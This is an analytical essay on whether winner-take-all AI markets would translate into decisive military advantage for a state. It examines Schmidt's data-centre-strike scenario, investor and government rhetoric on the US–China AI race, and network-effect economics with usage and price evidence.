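# Winner-take-all markets and decisive military advantage in AI

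## Two claims about winning in AI

A winner-take-all market is one in which a single seller ends up with nearly all the revenue. If a few sellers split it, the market is usually called winner-take-most. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including by force, whatever they do in response. Investors apply the first idea to artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and strategists apply the second to countries, mostly the United States and China. People often combine the two, arguing roughly that because the company that gets ahead in AI will take the market, the country that gets ahead will dominate the world.

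Both claims concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models on large amounts of computing power, or compute, in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. A data centre can use as much electricity as a city. The prize in most of the security arguments is superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

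### A higher bar than military superiority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as a lead, in technology and other respects, great enough to bring its holder "complete world domination".

An ordinary military edge, such as better aircraft or a larger navy, improves a state's odds in a war and perhaps its terms in a negotiation, but the other side can still fight, find allies, copy the aircraft or retaliate. A decisive advantage has to overcome all of these responses, from every rival at once. It also depends on what the rivals have. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an EA Forum reference entry, notes that a technology able to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may require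 much more than the ability to threaten destruction. Several states can already destroy one another's cities with nuclear weapons, but this doesn't let any of them control the others.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish between two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. One of their examples is an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance and let the state that held it decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage, because a state with subnuclear dominance could still be hit by nuclear retaliation.

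History offers few clear cases, and even sole possession of the atomic bomb is a doubtful one, which suggests that the bar is high. Bostrom writes only that the United States may have had such an advantage, or been in a position to get one, while it alone had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

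Many people who want their country to race for advanced AI are vague about how large an advantage would count as winning. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that they typically avoid Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", which could mean either a strong edge or something close to domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of AI progress was reportedly read in US policy circles, predicts "a decisive economic and military advantage", using "decisive" for both the market claim and the military claim.

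### Six months behind

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has gone further, giving one claim as the reason for the other. He did so in an on-stage interview in April 2025, which TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist lists as "The AI revolution is underhyped". The wording below comes from Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*.

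Schmidt casts the interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, as the good guy and himself as the bad guy. Both are on the path to superintelligence, and the good guy is six months ahead. Schmidt says that being six months behind sounds tolerable but is not, because these are "network-effect businesses", in which "it is the slope of your improvement that determines everything". He describes a leading AI company that has 1,000 programmers and is creating a million AI programmers, which need only electricity and do not quit. The company's progress speeds up, and speeds up more as superintelligence gets closer. Sidhu concludes that the follower will never catch up. Schmidt agrees and adds that the leader now has the tools to destroy the follower.

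The follower therefore tries to steal the leader's code, then to plant spies, then to tamper with the leader's model, but the leader's defences stop him each time. His only remaining option is "Bomb your data center." Schmidt estimates that this is about five years away and reports that "legitimate people" already call preemption the only solution.

Schmidt meant the scenario as more than a provocation for one audience. Goldman (2025) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* that he repeated it in a keynote speech in Washington that June. In her account, the follower bombs the leader to stop it "from becoming permanently dominant". In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, a magazine article from December, Schmidt (2025) instead describes "multiple overlapping contests" and a China that bets on adopting AI widely while American companies pursue human-level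 systems. That picture is hard to reconcile with a single race between two competitors. The April version is still the one worth examining, because it contains every step needed to argue from markets to war.

### The argument in six steps

| Step | In Schmidt's talk | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The market tips to one firm | "These are network-effect businesses" | Economic |
| 2. The lead widens by itself | A million AI programmers steepen the leader's curve | Economic |
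| 3. Rivals cannot catch up | "I will not be able to catch you" | Economic |
| 4. The lead gives the power to disable rivals | The leader has the tools to "destroy me" | Military |
| 5. That power is permanent | The leader has "the keys to control the entire world" | Military |
| 6. So the rival must strike first | "Bomb your data center" | Military |

"Economic" here covers research and production as well as sales. Schmidt's argument changes from economic to military between two neighbouring sentences in the talk, from "I will not be able to catch you" to "destroy me", and he says nothing to connect them. His "you" also changes, from a company that creates programmers (he names OpenAI and Google's Gemini) to something like a state that threatens to destroy an adversary. Winning a market does not give a company an army, and the government of the country where its data centres are located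 already has one.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made this point in the 2014 reading group. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also requires heavy investment in personnel and equipment. He therefore considered it significantly more likely that an economically dominant firm would have its assets confiscated by force than that it would start taking the world's resources. He added that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. That starting budget is now badly out of date. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts the AI investment that US technology firms have committed to at over $800 billion a year. The point about confiscation has held up better, since it depends on who has the soldiers. Christiano did allow that if the importance of AI research rose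 very suddenly, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% before anyone had reacted. On this view, a firm would move from economic to military power through speed and surprise rather than market share.

The claim that rivals cannot catch up also has problems. Schmidt says in the same talk that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found more efficient algorithms under American chip restrictions, and that American companies adopted them immediately because DeepSeek had published its work. Chinese companies could presumably adopt American advances just as quickly. Schmidt's claim also requires the leader to defeat theft, infiltration and tampering. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is unrealistic at present. They report that observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and that stopping a determined state takes level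 5. A rival that can steal the model has less reason to bomb the data centre, so Schmidt's scenario requires the leader's software to be secure while its data centre is vulnerable to attack.

Schmidt gives no separate argument that the leader's power would be permanent. He has argued that the lead will last, and he assumes that the power will last with it. But the leader's power could end while its lead continues, because a follower that never catches up may still become able to defend itself or do unacceptable damage in return.

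### Users and programmers

The weakest step is the first, where Schmidt explains a runaway lead by calling AI a network-effect business. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Telephones are the standard example. One telephone is useless, and each new subscriber gives the others one more person to call. Because the number of users matters so much, a mediocre product with many users can hold off a better one with few.

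Schmidt then describes a different process, recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up research further. His million AI programmers write software that produces better AI, which writes better software. They are not customers, and their value does not come from a network of other users. Earlier in the talk, Schmidt lists recursive self-improvement that people cannot control among the developments at which they should "unplug" a system. But when he turns to the rivalry with China, he uses the vocabulary of internet companies instead.

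The two mechanisms are separate because each can operate without the other. A secret government laboratory with a million AI programmers would still accelerate without any customers, and a messaging service with no AI programmers would still attract users because their friends were already there. The claims also require different evidence. To test whether AI has network effects, one would check whether users benefit from one another's presence and whether they stay when a better model appears. Evidence on whether AI research accelerates itself would come from inside the laboratories, where one could measure how much faster the work goes with AI than without.

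Bostrom based his case for a decisive advantage on the second kind of process, for which he also gave a growth model. His case doesn't depend on network effects. One of his examples uses the same six-month gap as Schmidt's. Suppose an AI project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start then reaches superintelligence in month 12, while its rival reaches the point of self-driven improvement only in month 15.

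Left alone, though, that rival would reach superintelligence in month 18, still exactly six months behind. In Bostrom's version, the follower fails to catch up because the leader uses its power during the interval to disable it. Schmidt argues that the follower cannot catch up because the curve is so steep, and that this is where the leader's power comes from. If Bostrom is right, anyone assessing the danger would need to estimate what a leader could do to a nuclear-armed rival in a few months, and the steepness of the curve would matter only because it determines how large the leader's advantage is during those months.

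### Preemption and prevention

A preemptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In Schmidt's story, the good guy is developing a model and is not about to attack, but the bad guy bombs the data centre because of what the finished model would let the good guy do. Schmidt calls this preemption, though it fits the definition of a preventive attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote and which came out a month before the talk, uses the more accurate term "preventive action" for sabotage and attacks on data centres. It proposes that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage.

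Whether a strike is called preemptive or preventive affects what would count as a justification. A government considering a preemptive strike can look for evidence such as fuelled missiles and moving troops, but for a preventive strike it has only a forecast. In Schmidt's scenario, that forecast includes every step from the tipping market to permanent power, so an error about network effects would become one of the reasons for bombing another country.

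### What follows if the inference fails

Schmidt mistakenly treats two processes as one, so he uses a premise about the first to support a conclusion about the second. The premise does not support that conclusion, but this does not show that the conclusion is false, because other people have reached it through arguments that do not involve markets.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but describe one such route fairly. Artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, could automate most or all labour. Large groups of such systems would speed up economic and technological progress, and a massive lead in wealth and technology would become a military lead. A country could take this route even if five AI companies split its home market evenly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest a more direct route,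 in which AI might remove an enemy's ability to strike back by finding its nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work.

These arguments may fail as well, but they have to be refuted separately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the one they discuss because progress may come in many small increments. AI at "level 30" might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but give no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The value of a six-month lead then depends on how many levels AI advances in six months, which can't be determined from facts about customers.

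Sceptics can make the same error. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, objects that the case for decisive advantage "assumes a winner-take-all dynamic", and cites market evidence against that dynamic. In 2025 the most-used model in Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month. Recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. Graylin also has objections that don't depend on markets, such as the devastating retaliation that would follow any attack. But this one reverses Schmidt's inference, arguing from no winner in the market to no winner between states, and it too fails to show that the first implies the second. The changes in Cursor usage are good evidence that no single seller is taking that market, but they don't indicate whether a navy can find its rival's submarines.

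## How investor expectations enter security arguments

Three years before his TED talk, Schmidt argued more carefully from markets to national security in an essay for the journal *Daedalus*. *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (Schmidt, 2022) begins with what he calls network platforms, digital services whose value comes from bringing very large numbers of users together. Because of these network effects, competition shrinks until only a "handful of major players" remain in each service. Many countries then depend on platforms that foreigners designed and host, and a foreign government could threaten to withdraw one in a crisis. Schmidt concludes that if Chinese firms win this contest, China can collect data from the platforms' users abroad and will gain "greater leverage to conform the world to its goals".

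This market argument supports only a modest conclusion, since leverage over the countries that use a platform is much weaker than the ability to disarm them, and Schmidt himself calls the threat of withdrawal hypothetical. His military argument comes later in the essay and doesn't involve platforms. He argues that AI might locate nuclear forces that hide under the sea or move on land, which would weaken a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Near the end, he writes that economic and security competition "will proceed in parallel".

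The essay and the later talk also differ on whether a lead can last. In 2022 Schmidt thought China could become the world's leading AI power within a decade. He also expected AI weapons to spread quickly, because a trained system is easy to copy and runs on relatively small machines. In April 2025 he told an audience that a follower six months behind would never catch up. Presumably his view of AI that improves AI had changed, though he still used the vocabulary of networks.

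### "Too far ahead"

In 2023 TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic pitch deck, a set of slides for investors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the deck's best-known line, that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Because the line refers to "companies" in the plural, it forecasts a small leading group, which is a winner-take-most market at the strongest.

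The line includes no reason why the lead would last. The deck calls Anthropic's planned model a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", but TechCrunch took this as a reference to constitutional AI, a training technique the company had already developed. Such a technique is much more limited than AI that takes over a laboratory's research.

The deck named years, so its forecast can be compared with events. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, found that industry leaders and experts put Chinese models a few months behind American ones in January 2026. Graylin, writing a little later, puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The deck could still be right, because the "subsequent cycles" have only begun, but the gap was narrowing as they started.

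### Military superiority in 2024

The following year several writers applied the same expectation to states. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the forecast mentioned in the previous section. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He bases this claim on the pace of AI research rather than on competition for customers. If research accelerates explosively, he argues, a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The leader could then have far better sensors and targeting, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

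Investors also linked winning in AI to military superiority. Ma (2024) reports a September 2024 television interview in which Mark Cuban, a billionaire investor, defended the idea that the US government should favour certain investments. "Whoever wins AI has the best military," Cuban said, adding that there was no question about it. In the reported remarks, he didn't explain why the winner would have the best military.

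Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October. Besides the "robust military superiority" already quoted, it contains the hope that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". He calls this an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Anthropic had told investors that the leading companies would stay ahead, and the next year its chief executive told the public that the leading democracies might. Of all the statements here, these two come closest to an investor claim turning into a security claim. But the essay has "may be able to" where the deck has "will be", and a recycled sales pitch would probably have kept the deck's confidence.

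In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged that the case for a race to superintelligence was gaining influence but had so far had little effect on military or industrial policy. They thought most US politicians still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require such a race.

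### The largest ecosystem

The White House published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. The plan opens by announcing a race for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will decide which standards the rest of the world uses, and will also gain "broad economic and military benefits". The government's website for the plan repeats this sentence but replaces "military" with "security".

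This is a premise about markets. An ecosystem presumably means the developers, products and customers that gather around a country's AI, and a large one attracts more of each until others have to build to its standards. The third part of *America's AI Action Plan* follows from this premise and calls on the United States to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". The White House (2025) released the plan with a statement from Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, who wanted the world to continue "to run on American technology". In his 2022 essay, Schmidt had worried that the world would run on Chinese platforms.

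The plan's opening claim doesn't explain how setting standards produces military benefits. A country could write the standard for mobile phones without acquiring a better army. "Broad benefits" is also weaker than "global dominance", and neither amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. The space race is an awkward precedent for the plan to cite, because the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon but could still destroy American cities with nuclear missiles for the rest of its existence.

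The shortest version is President Trump's September 2026 post on his social network, "Whoever wins AI, wins," reported in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). In the same batch of posts, he rejected calls from AI executives to slow development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the slogan alongside his assurance that "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." Because the second "wins" has no object, a reader can supply a market, a war or an era of prosperity, and the slogan sounds equally true with each.

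### What each statement rests on

The table sorts these statements by the support given for each: a premise about markets, self-improving AI, a historical precedent, or none.

| Date | Statement | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Schmidt: the country whose platforms win gains leverage over others | Market premise |
| 2023 | Anthropic's deck: leading companies will be "too far ahead" | None in the line itself; "self-teaching" hints at self-improving AI |
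| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: "a decisive military advantage" | Self-improving AI, with nuclear weapons as the military precedent |
| September 2024 | Cuban: the winner "has the best military" | None |
| October 2024 | Amodei: "a durable advantage" for democracies | The end of the Cold War as a precedent; Amadori and colleagues connect his similar wording elsewhere with self-improving AI |
| July 2025 | *America’s AI Action Plan*: the "largest AI ecosystem" sets standards and reaps benefits | Market premise, with the space race as precedent |
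| September 2026 | Trump: "Whoever wins AI, wins" | None |

The two statements based on market arguments have the milder conclusions, leverage in one and broad benefits in the other. The strongest conclusion, Aschenbrenner's, is based on self-improving AI. Seven prominent statements are too few to prove much, but they don't fit well with the simple explanation that investors' ideas about markets produced the belief in decisive advantage. Schmidt's TED talk is unusual in linking network effects to the most extreme military conclusion.

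### How the idea could travel

Some of the people who advise governments on AI have also run or financed technology companies. Schmidt led Google, was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent government panel, from 2019 to 2021. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes the venture capitalist David Sacks as both an influential AI adviser to Trump and a host of the *All-In* podcast. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Action Plan*, the podcast co-hosted "Winning the AI Race", the event where the administration launched its plan. In September 2026 Trump spoke by phone to thousands of executives, investors and founders at the podcast's summit. In a transcript from the American Presidency Project, Lisa Su, who heads the chip company AMD, assures Trump that "we are all in" on America winning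 the AI race.

This is good evidence of access, but Schmidt has not always made the same argument about AI advantage. The commission he chaired emphasized putting AI to use, writing in its 2021 final report that "whoever translates AI developments into applications first will have the advantage" (quoted in Sitaraman and Pascal, *The National Security Case for Public AI*). A country could act on that claim while buying its models from someone else. Schmidt has put his name to three accounts of AI advantage in four years, so knowing where he worked does not show which one a government heard from him.

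Officials and investors also use the same measures. Schmidt pointed out in 2022 that nuclear warheads can be counted and their yields known, whereas AI capabilities keep changing and are hard to track. Rendall and colleagues make the same complaint four years later and add that existing assessments of AI are often wrong. Without a military count, people who want to know which country is ahead turn to benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, and to figures on usage and market share. Schmidt ranks countries using the Global AI Index, which combines 143 indicators, including commercial activity, into a national score. When Trump said in January 2026 that "We're leading China by a lot", Tuquero rated the claim half true, based largely on how many months Chinese models were behind. Graylin uses commercial measures as evidence of China's strength, noting that in April 2026 four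 of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

Borrowing business measures is the easiest of the possible channels to document, because the measures appear in the texts. It may also be the one writers are least aware of. Someone who treats a model's popularity as a sign of national power has carried over an assumption from business, even if they don't believe that one firm will take the market.

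Critics most often cite lobbying as the channel. Sitaraman and Pascal say it has become common in Washington to argue that the United States needs its leading AI companies to beat China, so anything that restrains those companies, such as regulation or antitrust enforcement, will make the country lose. Large public spending on research is the only government action exempt from this argument. Their main example is a July 2024 newspaper article by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who offered a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI and wrote that "There is no third option". Graylin says that the loudest supporters of the decisive-advantage thesis are AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government funding. He also objects to the premise behind the call for lighter regulation, since China regulates its AI industry heavily.

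The business response to the 2025 plan offers some evidence of this, as companies that stood to gain from deregulation readily repeated the language of the race. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects endorsements, including one from Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who praised the plan's mission "to win the AI race" by removing roadblocks. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, welcomed easier permits and infrastructure spending.

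By September 2026, though, several of the best-known executives were asking for the opposite. Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reports that Amodei had published a 3,800-word essay in favour of slower development, and that Altman had written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump now used competition with China as an argument against the companies, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. According to Basu, Sacks and his co-hosts linked the alarm to the coming elections and to the threat from open-source AI, which people can download and run themselves. Their suspicion may be partly right, since incumbents can profit from rules that burden cheaper rivals. But a desire to avoid regulation can't explain why Amodei and Altman asked for it,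 or why Trump kept making the race argument when they did. Some in the industry still wanted faster development. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

To judge whether a lead in AI will become decisive, a government needs forecasts about models that don't exist yet, and many of the best-placed forecasters work for the companies building them. Katzke and Futerman support their account of the racing argument with quotations from a former OpenAI researcher and the head of Anthropic. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else. They cite Anthropic's pitch deck as part of their evidence that experts expect an insurmountable lead. The deck is poor evidence of what experts believe,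 because a company raising money has an incentive to tell investors that its lead will last.

There is less evidence about governments. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that years of contracting out technical work have left the US government with too few experts, and that hiring more would help it evaluate what companies sell. Graylin reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025, but he concedes that policymakers may have intelligence assessments that the public can't see. A shortage of in-house experts would make officials more likely to adopt a company's forecast, but no one has traced an official's belief in decisive advantage to a particular forecast or investor presentation.

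The shared words and shared people could have a common cause instead. Engineers in the laboratories may have come to expect self-improving AI and told both their investors and their contacts in government. The deck and Aschenbrenner's essay would then resemble each other even if neither had influenced the other. Changes in the market evidence offer a rough test of the two explanations. If security officials had taken their belief from the market, the narrowing gap and the cheap Chinese models should have weakened it. Trump's slogan appeared after both, so either the belief never depended on the market or such evidence has little effect on it.

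### An older idea

There is a good case that investor expectations never entered security arguments about AI. The vocabulary of decisive advantage comes largely from nuclear strategy, where the question has always been whether one side could strike first and escape retaliation. Katzke and Futerman cite the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* for the principle that a nuclear state protects itself by credibly committing to retaliate. They also cite a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set out to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by favouring weapons that would survive one. The statement was meant to prevent either side from gaining a decisive advantage. In Katzke and Futerman's analysis, superintelligence would create such an advantage only if military capability jumped very quickly and the other side's nuclear deterrent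 failed. Neither condition involves sales. Rendall and colleagues trace the underlying fear back to Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian, and a long line of writers who saw shifts in relative power as a cause of war.

The part about machines is also older than the investor statements. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers published an analysis of the "intelligence explosion" that self-improving AI might cause. Bostrom's book followed in 2014, nine years before the report of Anthropic's deck. Bostrom has also written about a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This concept comes from political philosophy and has no obvious origin in business. Critics of the AI race can also reconstruct the part about machines without referring to markets. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lists the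 assumptions behind the strong version of the race, including that AI can accelerate AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely.

This history shows that venture capital did not invent the idea, but it is less useful for explaining why the idea became popular when it did. Bostrom's book had been available for ten years when the commission recommended a new Manhattan Project, and during those years AI had grown from a research field into a heavily funded industry. Investors could have made an old idea more prominent without changing its content. Improvements in the models would also have made it more prominent, and the two effects can't be separated using the statements collected here.

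### Two critics of the analogy

Graylin objects that the decisive-advantage thesis assumes a winner-take-all market, as part of his broader criticism of the word "race". In his account, a simple race to a benchmark has a finish line and one winner, while in an arms race each side relies on secrecy and denial. An innovation race can have many winners, and a platform race has no end because the result depends on how widely people adopt each system. He thinks Washington is preparing for the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes in innovation and platforms.

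Graylin separates firms from states most clearly in his use of game theory. He suggests that commercial rivalry resembles a repeated stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by catching a stag together but can each settle for a hare alone. For national security he prefers a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to betray the other whatever the other does. If the two contests are different games, a result in one doesn't carry over to the other, and that includes his own market evidence. Graylin also has interests of his own, having spent much of a 35-year career helping American companies build technology businesses in China, so his figures should be checked as an investor's would be.

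*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School, the University of Cambridge's public policy school, offers two possible reasons why people keep describing AI as an arms race. The first is that the United States and China really are rivals, and the second is that their leading companies are fighting for market share in something close to a zero-sum game. The essay calls it "tempting, although misleading, to project the corporate battle to the nation state stage". It presents this projection as a possible explanation and does not quote any official who made the mistake. It also describes the companies' contest as oligopolistic, meaning that a few large firms share the market, so even the corporate battle may have no single winner.

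The essay argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, from which many countries can gain at once. It also argues that the arms-race metaphor harms countries other than the two leaders, because it turns economic policy into a choice of sides. These countries would do better to find out which foreign components, models and data they depend on. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, so every country, including the leaders, has such dependencies.

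But shared economic gains do not rule out a military imbalance. To reach its conclusion, the Bennett School also has to assume that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did over decades, and its essay dismisses as fanciful the idea that superintelligence could arrive within a year. Katzke and Futerman, who take the danger of superintelligence seriously, agree that if AI diffuses through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, because others could keep up. They disagree with the Bennett School about how fast AI might improve, which does not depend on whether companies and countries compete in the same way.

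## Network effects and switching costs

Schmidt starts from the claim that AI companies are "network-effect businesses". The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro set out the standard theory of such businesses in 1985, separating direct network effects from indirect ones. Telephone users benefit from one another directly, while owners of a games console benefit indirectly. Studios write games for a console because many people own it, and those games attract more owners.

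Katz and Shapiro also showed that outcomes depend heavily on expectations and compatibility. Buyers choose partly by guessing which network will be large, so a product can win because people expect it to. A firm with a large network often prefers to keep its product incompatible with its rivals', because its size is no longer an advantage if users of every network can reach each other. For example, a small phone company loses little by being small if its customers can call anyone in the country.

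In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur explained how early adoption can lock a market into one product by accident. In his model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. One kind prefers technology A, the other prefers B, and both get more out of a technology the more people already use it. At first, everyone buys what they like. Eventually a chance run of buyers who prefer, say, A puts it so far ahead that from then on even people who prefer B choose A. The winner can be the worse technology, and nobody can predict in advance which one will win.

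### When a market tips

A model with two products shows how strong a network effect has to be. Suppose two messaging services, A and B, are equally good. Users' tastes lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with A at one end and B at the other. A user at point x loses tx by choosing A and t(1 − x) by choosing B, so t measures the spread of tastes. Every user also gains a multiplied by the share of people on the same service, so a measures the strength of the network effect. In each round, people look at A's current share, s, and choose again. The user who is indifferent between the two sits where

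as − tx = a(1 − s) − t(1 − x)

Everyone on A's side of that point chooses A, so solving for x gives A's next share, which can't fall below 0 or rise above 100%:

next share = 1/2 + (a/t)(s − 1/2)

Each round multiplies A's lead over an even split by a/t. If A starts with 55% and a/t is 2, its share rises to 60%, 70%, 90% and then 100%. If a/t is 0.5, its share falls from 55% to 52.5%, then to 51.25%, and continues towards 50%. The market tips when a exceeds t, meaning people care more about using the same product as others than about using the one they like.

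Once a market has tipped, a better product may not displace the winner. Suppose everyone uses A, and B improves until it is worth t more than A to every user. Without a network effect, that improvement would win B the whole market. With a network effect where a/t is 2, B wins no users, because even the user who most prefers B would gain nothing by switching alone.

Multi-homing, which means using several competing suppliers at the same time, weakens this process. If a share m of people use both services, users of either one can reach them, so they give neither service an advantage. The network effect among everyone else falls from a to a(1 − m). With a/t at 2 and 60% of people using both, the multiplier is only 0.8, and A's 55% share of the remaining users drifts down to 54%, then 53.2%. A market that would have gone to one seller now stays split. (The model takes m as given. In practice,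 people are more likely to keep a second service if it is cheap and easy to set up.)

Switching costs are the money, time or function a customer loses by changing supplier. They keep customers with their current supplier, whereas network effects draw them to the larger product. In the same model with no network effect, a switching cost of one-tenth of t is enough to keep a 55–45 split from changing, which protects the second-placed firm as well as the first.

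### Facebook and ChatGPT

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks network effects are much weaker for AI models than for social networks. "If you were on Facebook, I needed to be on Facebook," he told Sweet (2026) in *Who'll win AI race?*, an interview from September. But he says a person can use Anthropic's Claude just fine while their friends use OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that switching between the two has so far been relatively easy. He considers it far from certain that AI companies will follow the winner-take-most pattern of search and social networking, although their valuations and spending are what he would expect of firms trying to dominate everything.

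Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reaches a similar conclusion about profits, arguing that AI laboratories will find it harder to lock customers in than the previous generation of software companies, most of which relied on network effects to make money. This was not yet the common view in 2024, when INET's *Neural Network Effects* urged policymakers to act quickly to keep AI models from becoming a winner-take-all market.

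Indirect effects are a better candidate, since a popular model could attract developers who build tools for it, and the tools could attract more users. But many of the tools aren't tied to one model. OpenRouter gives developers a single standard interface to hundreds of models and lets them name a fallback if their first choice fails. This is roughly the compatibility that Katz and Shapiro expected large firms to resist. Network effects probably do exist inside an organisation, where colleagues share instructions and tools written for one assistant. These effects give a company a reason to standardise on one supplier, but no reason to pick the same supplier as other companies.

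### A year of turnover

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how customers behave. It combines OpenRouter's public data on daily usage from January 2025 with Microsoft's records of which firms used which models on Azure, its cloud service, between July 2023 and June 2025. It measures usage in tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill their customers. The study covers developers and firms that build models into their own software, but not people who chat with ChatGPT. A shorter journal version (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) uses only the OpenRouter data.

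Leading models did not stay in the lead for long. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had been released by February. The leading company also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google then climbed above 40%, and in late August Elon Musk's xAI took customers from both with a fast, cheap coding model. If a had been larger than t, Anthropic's 50% share should have attracted most of the remaining users, but many of its existing users left.

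Some of the turnover among models, though, comes from customers switching to a newer model from the same supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of the previous Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new one rose, and usage of the major rival models barely changed.

Prices fell just as quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model able to match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, cost about a thousandth as much after two years. Furman cites a much smaller fall, from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.40, in a February 2026 article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026). The two comparisons use different methods, and a figure that always follows the cheapest model will fall faster. Furman attributes the fall to easy switching, which he says forced companies to pass their gains on to users.

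Competition doesn't fully explain the fall in prices, because the models also became cheaper to run, and even a monopolist usually lowers its price when its costs fall. The price of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, is better evidence of competition. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and that DeepSeek then entered the market at $0.55. Du infers that OpenAI's price had reflected market power more than cost. However, Du found no steady decline in prices at the top of the market, where companies could still charge a premium for their newest and most capable models.

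### Cheap models and expensive ones

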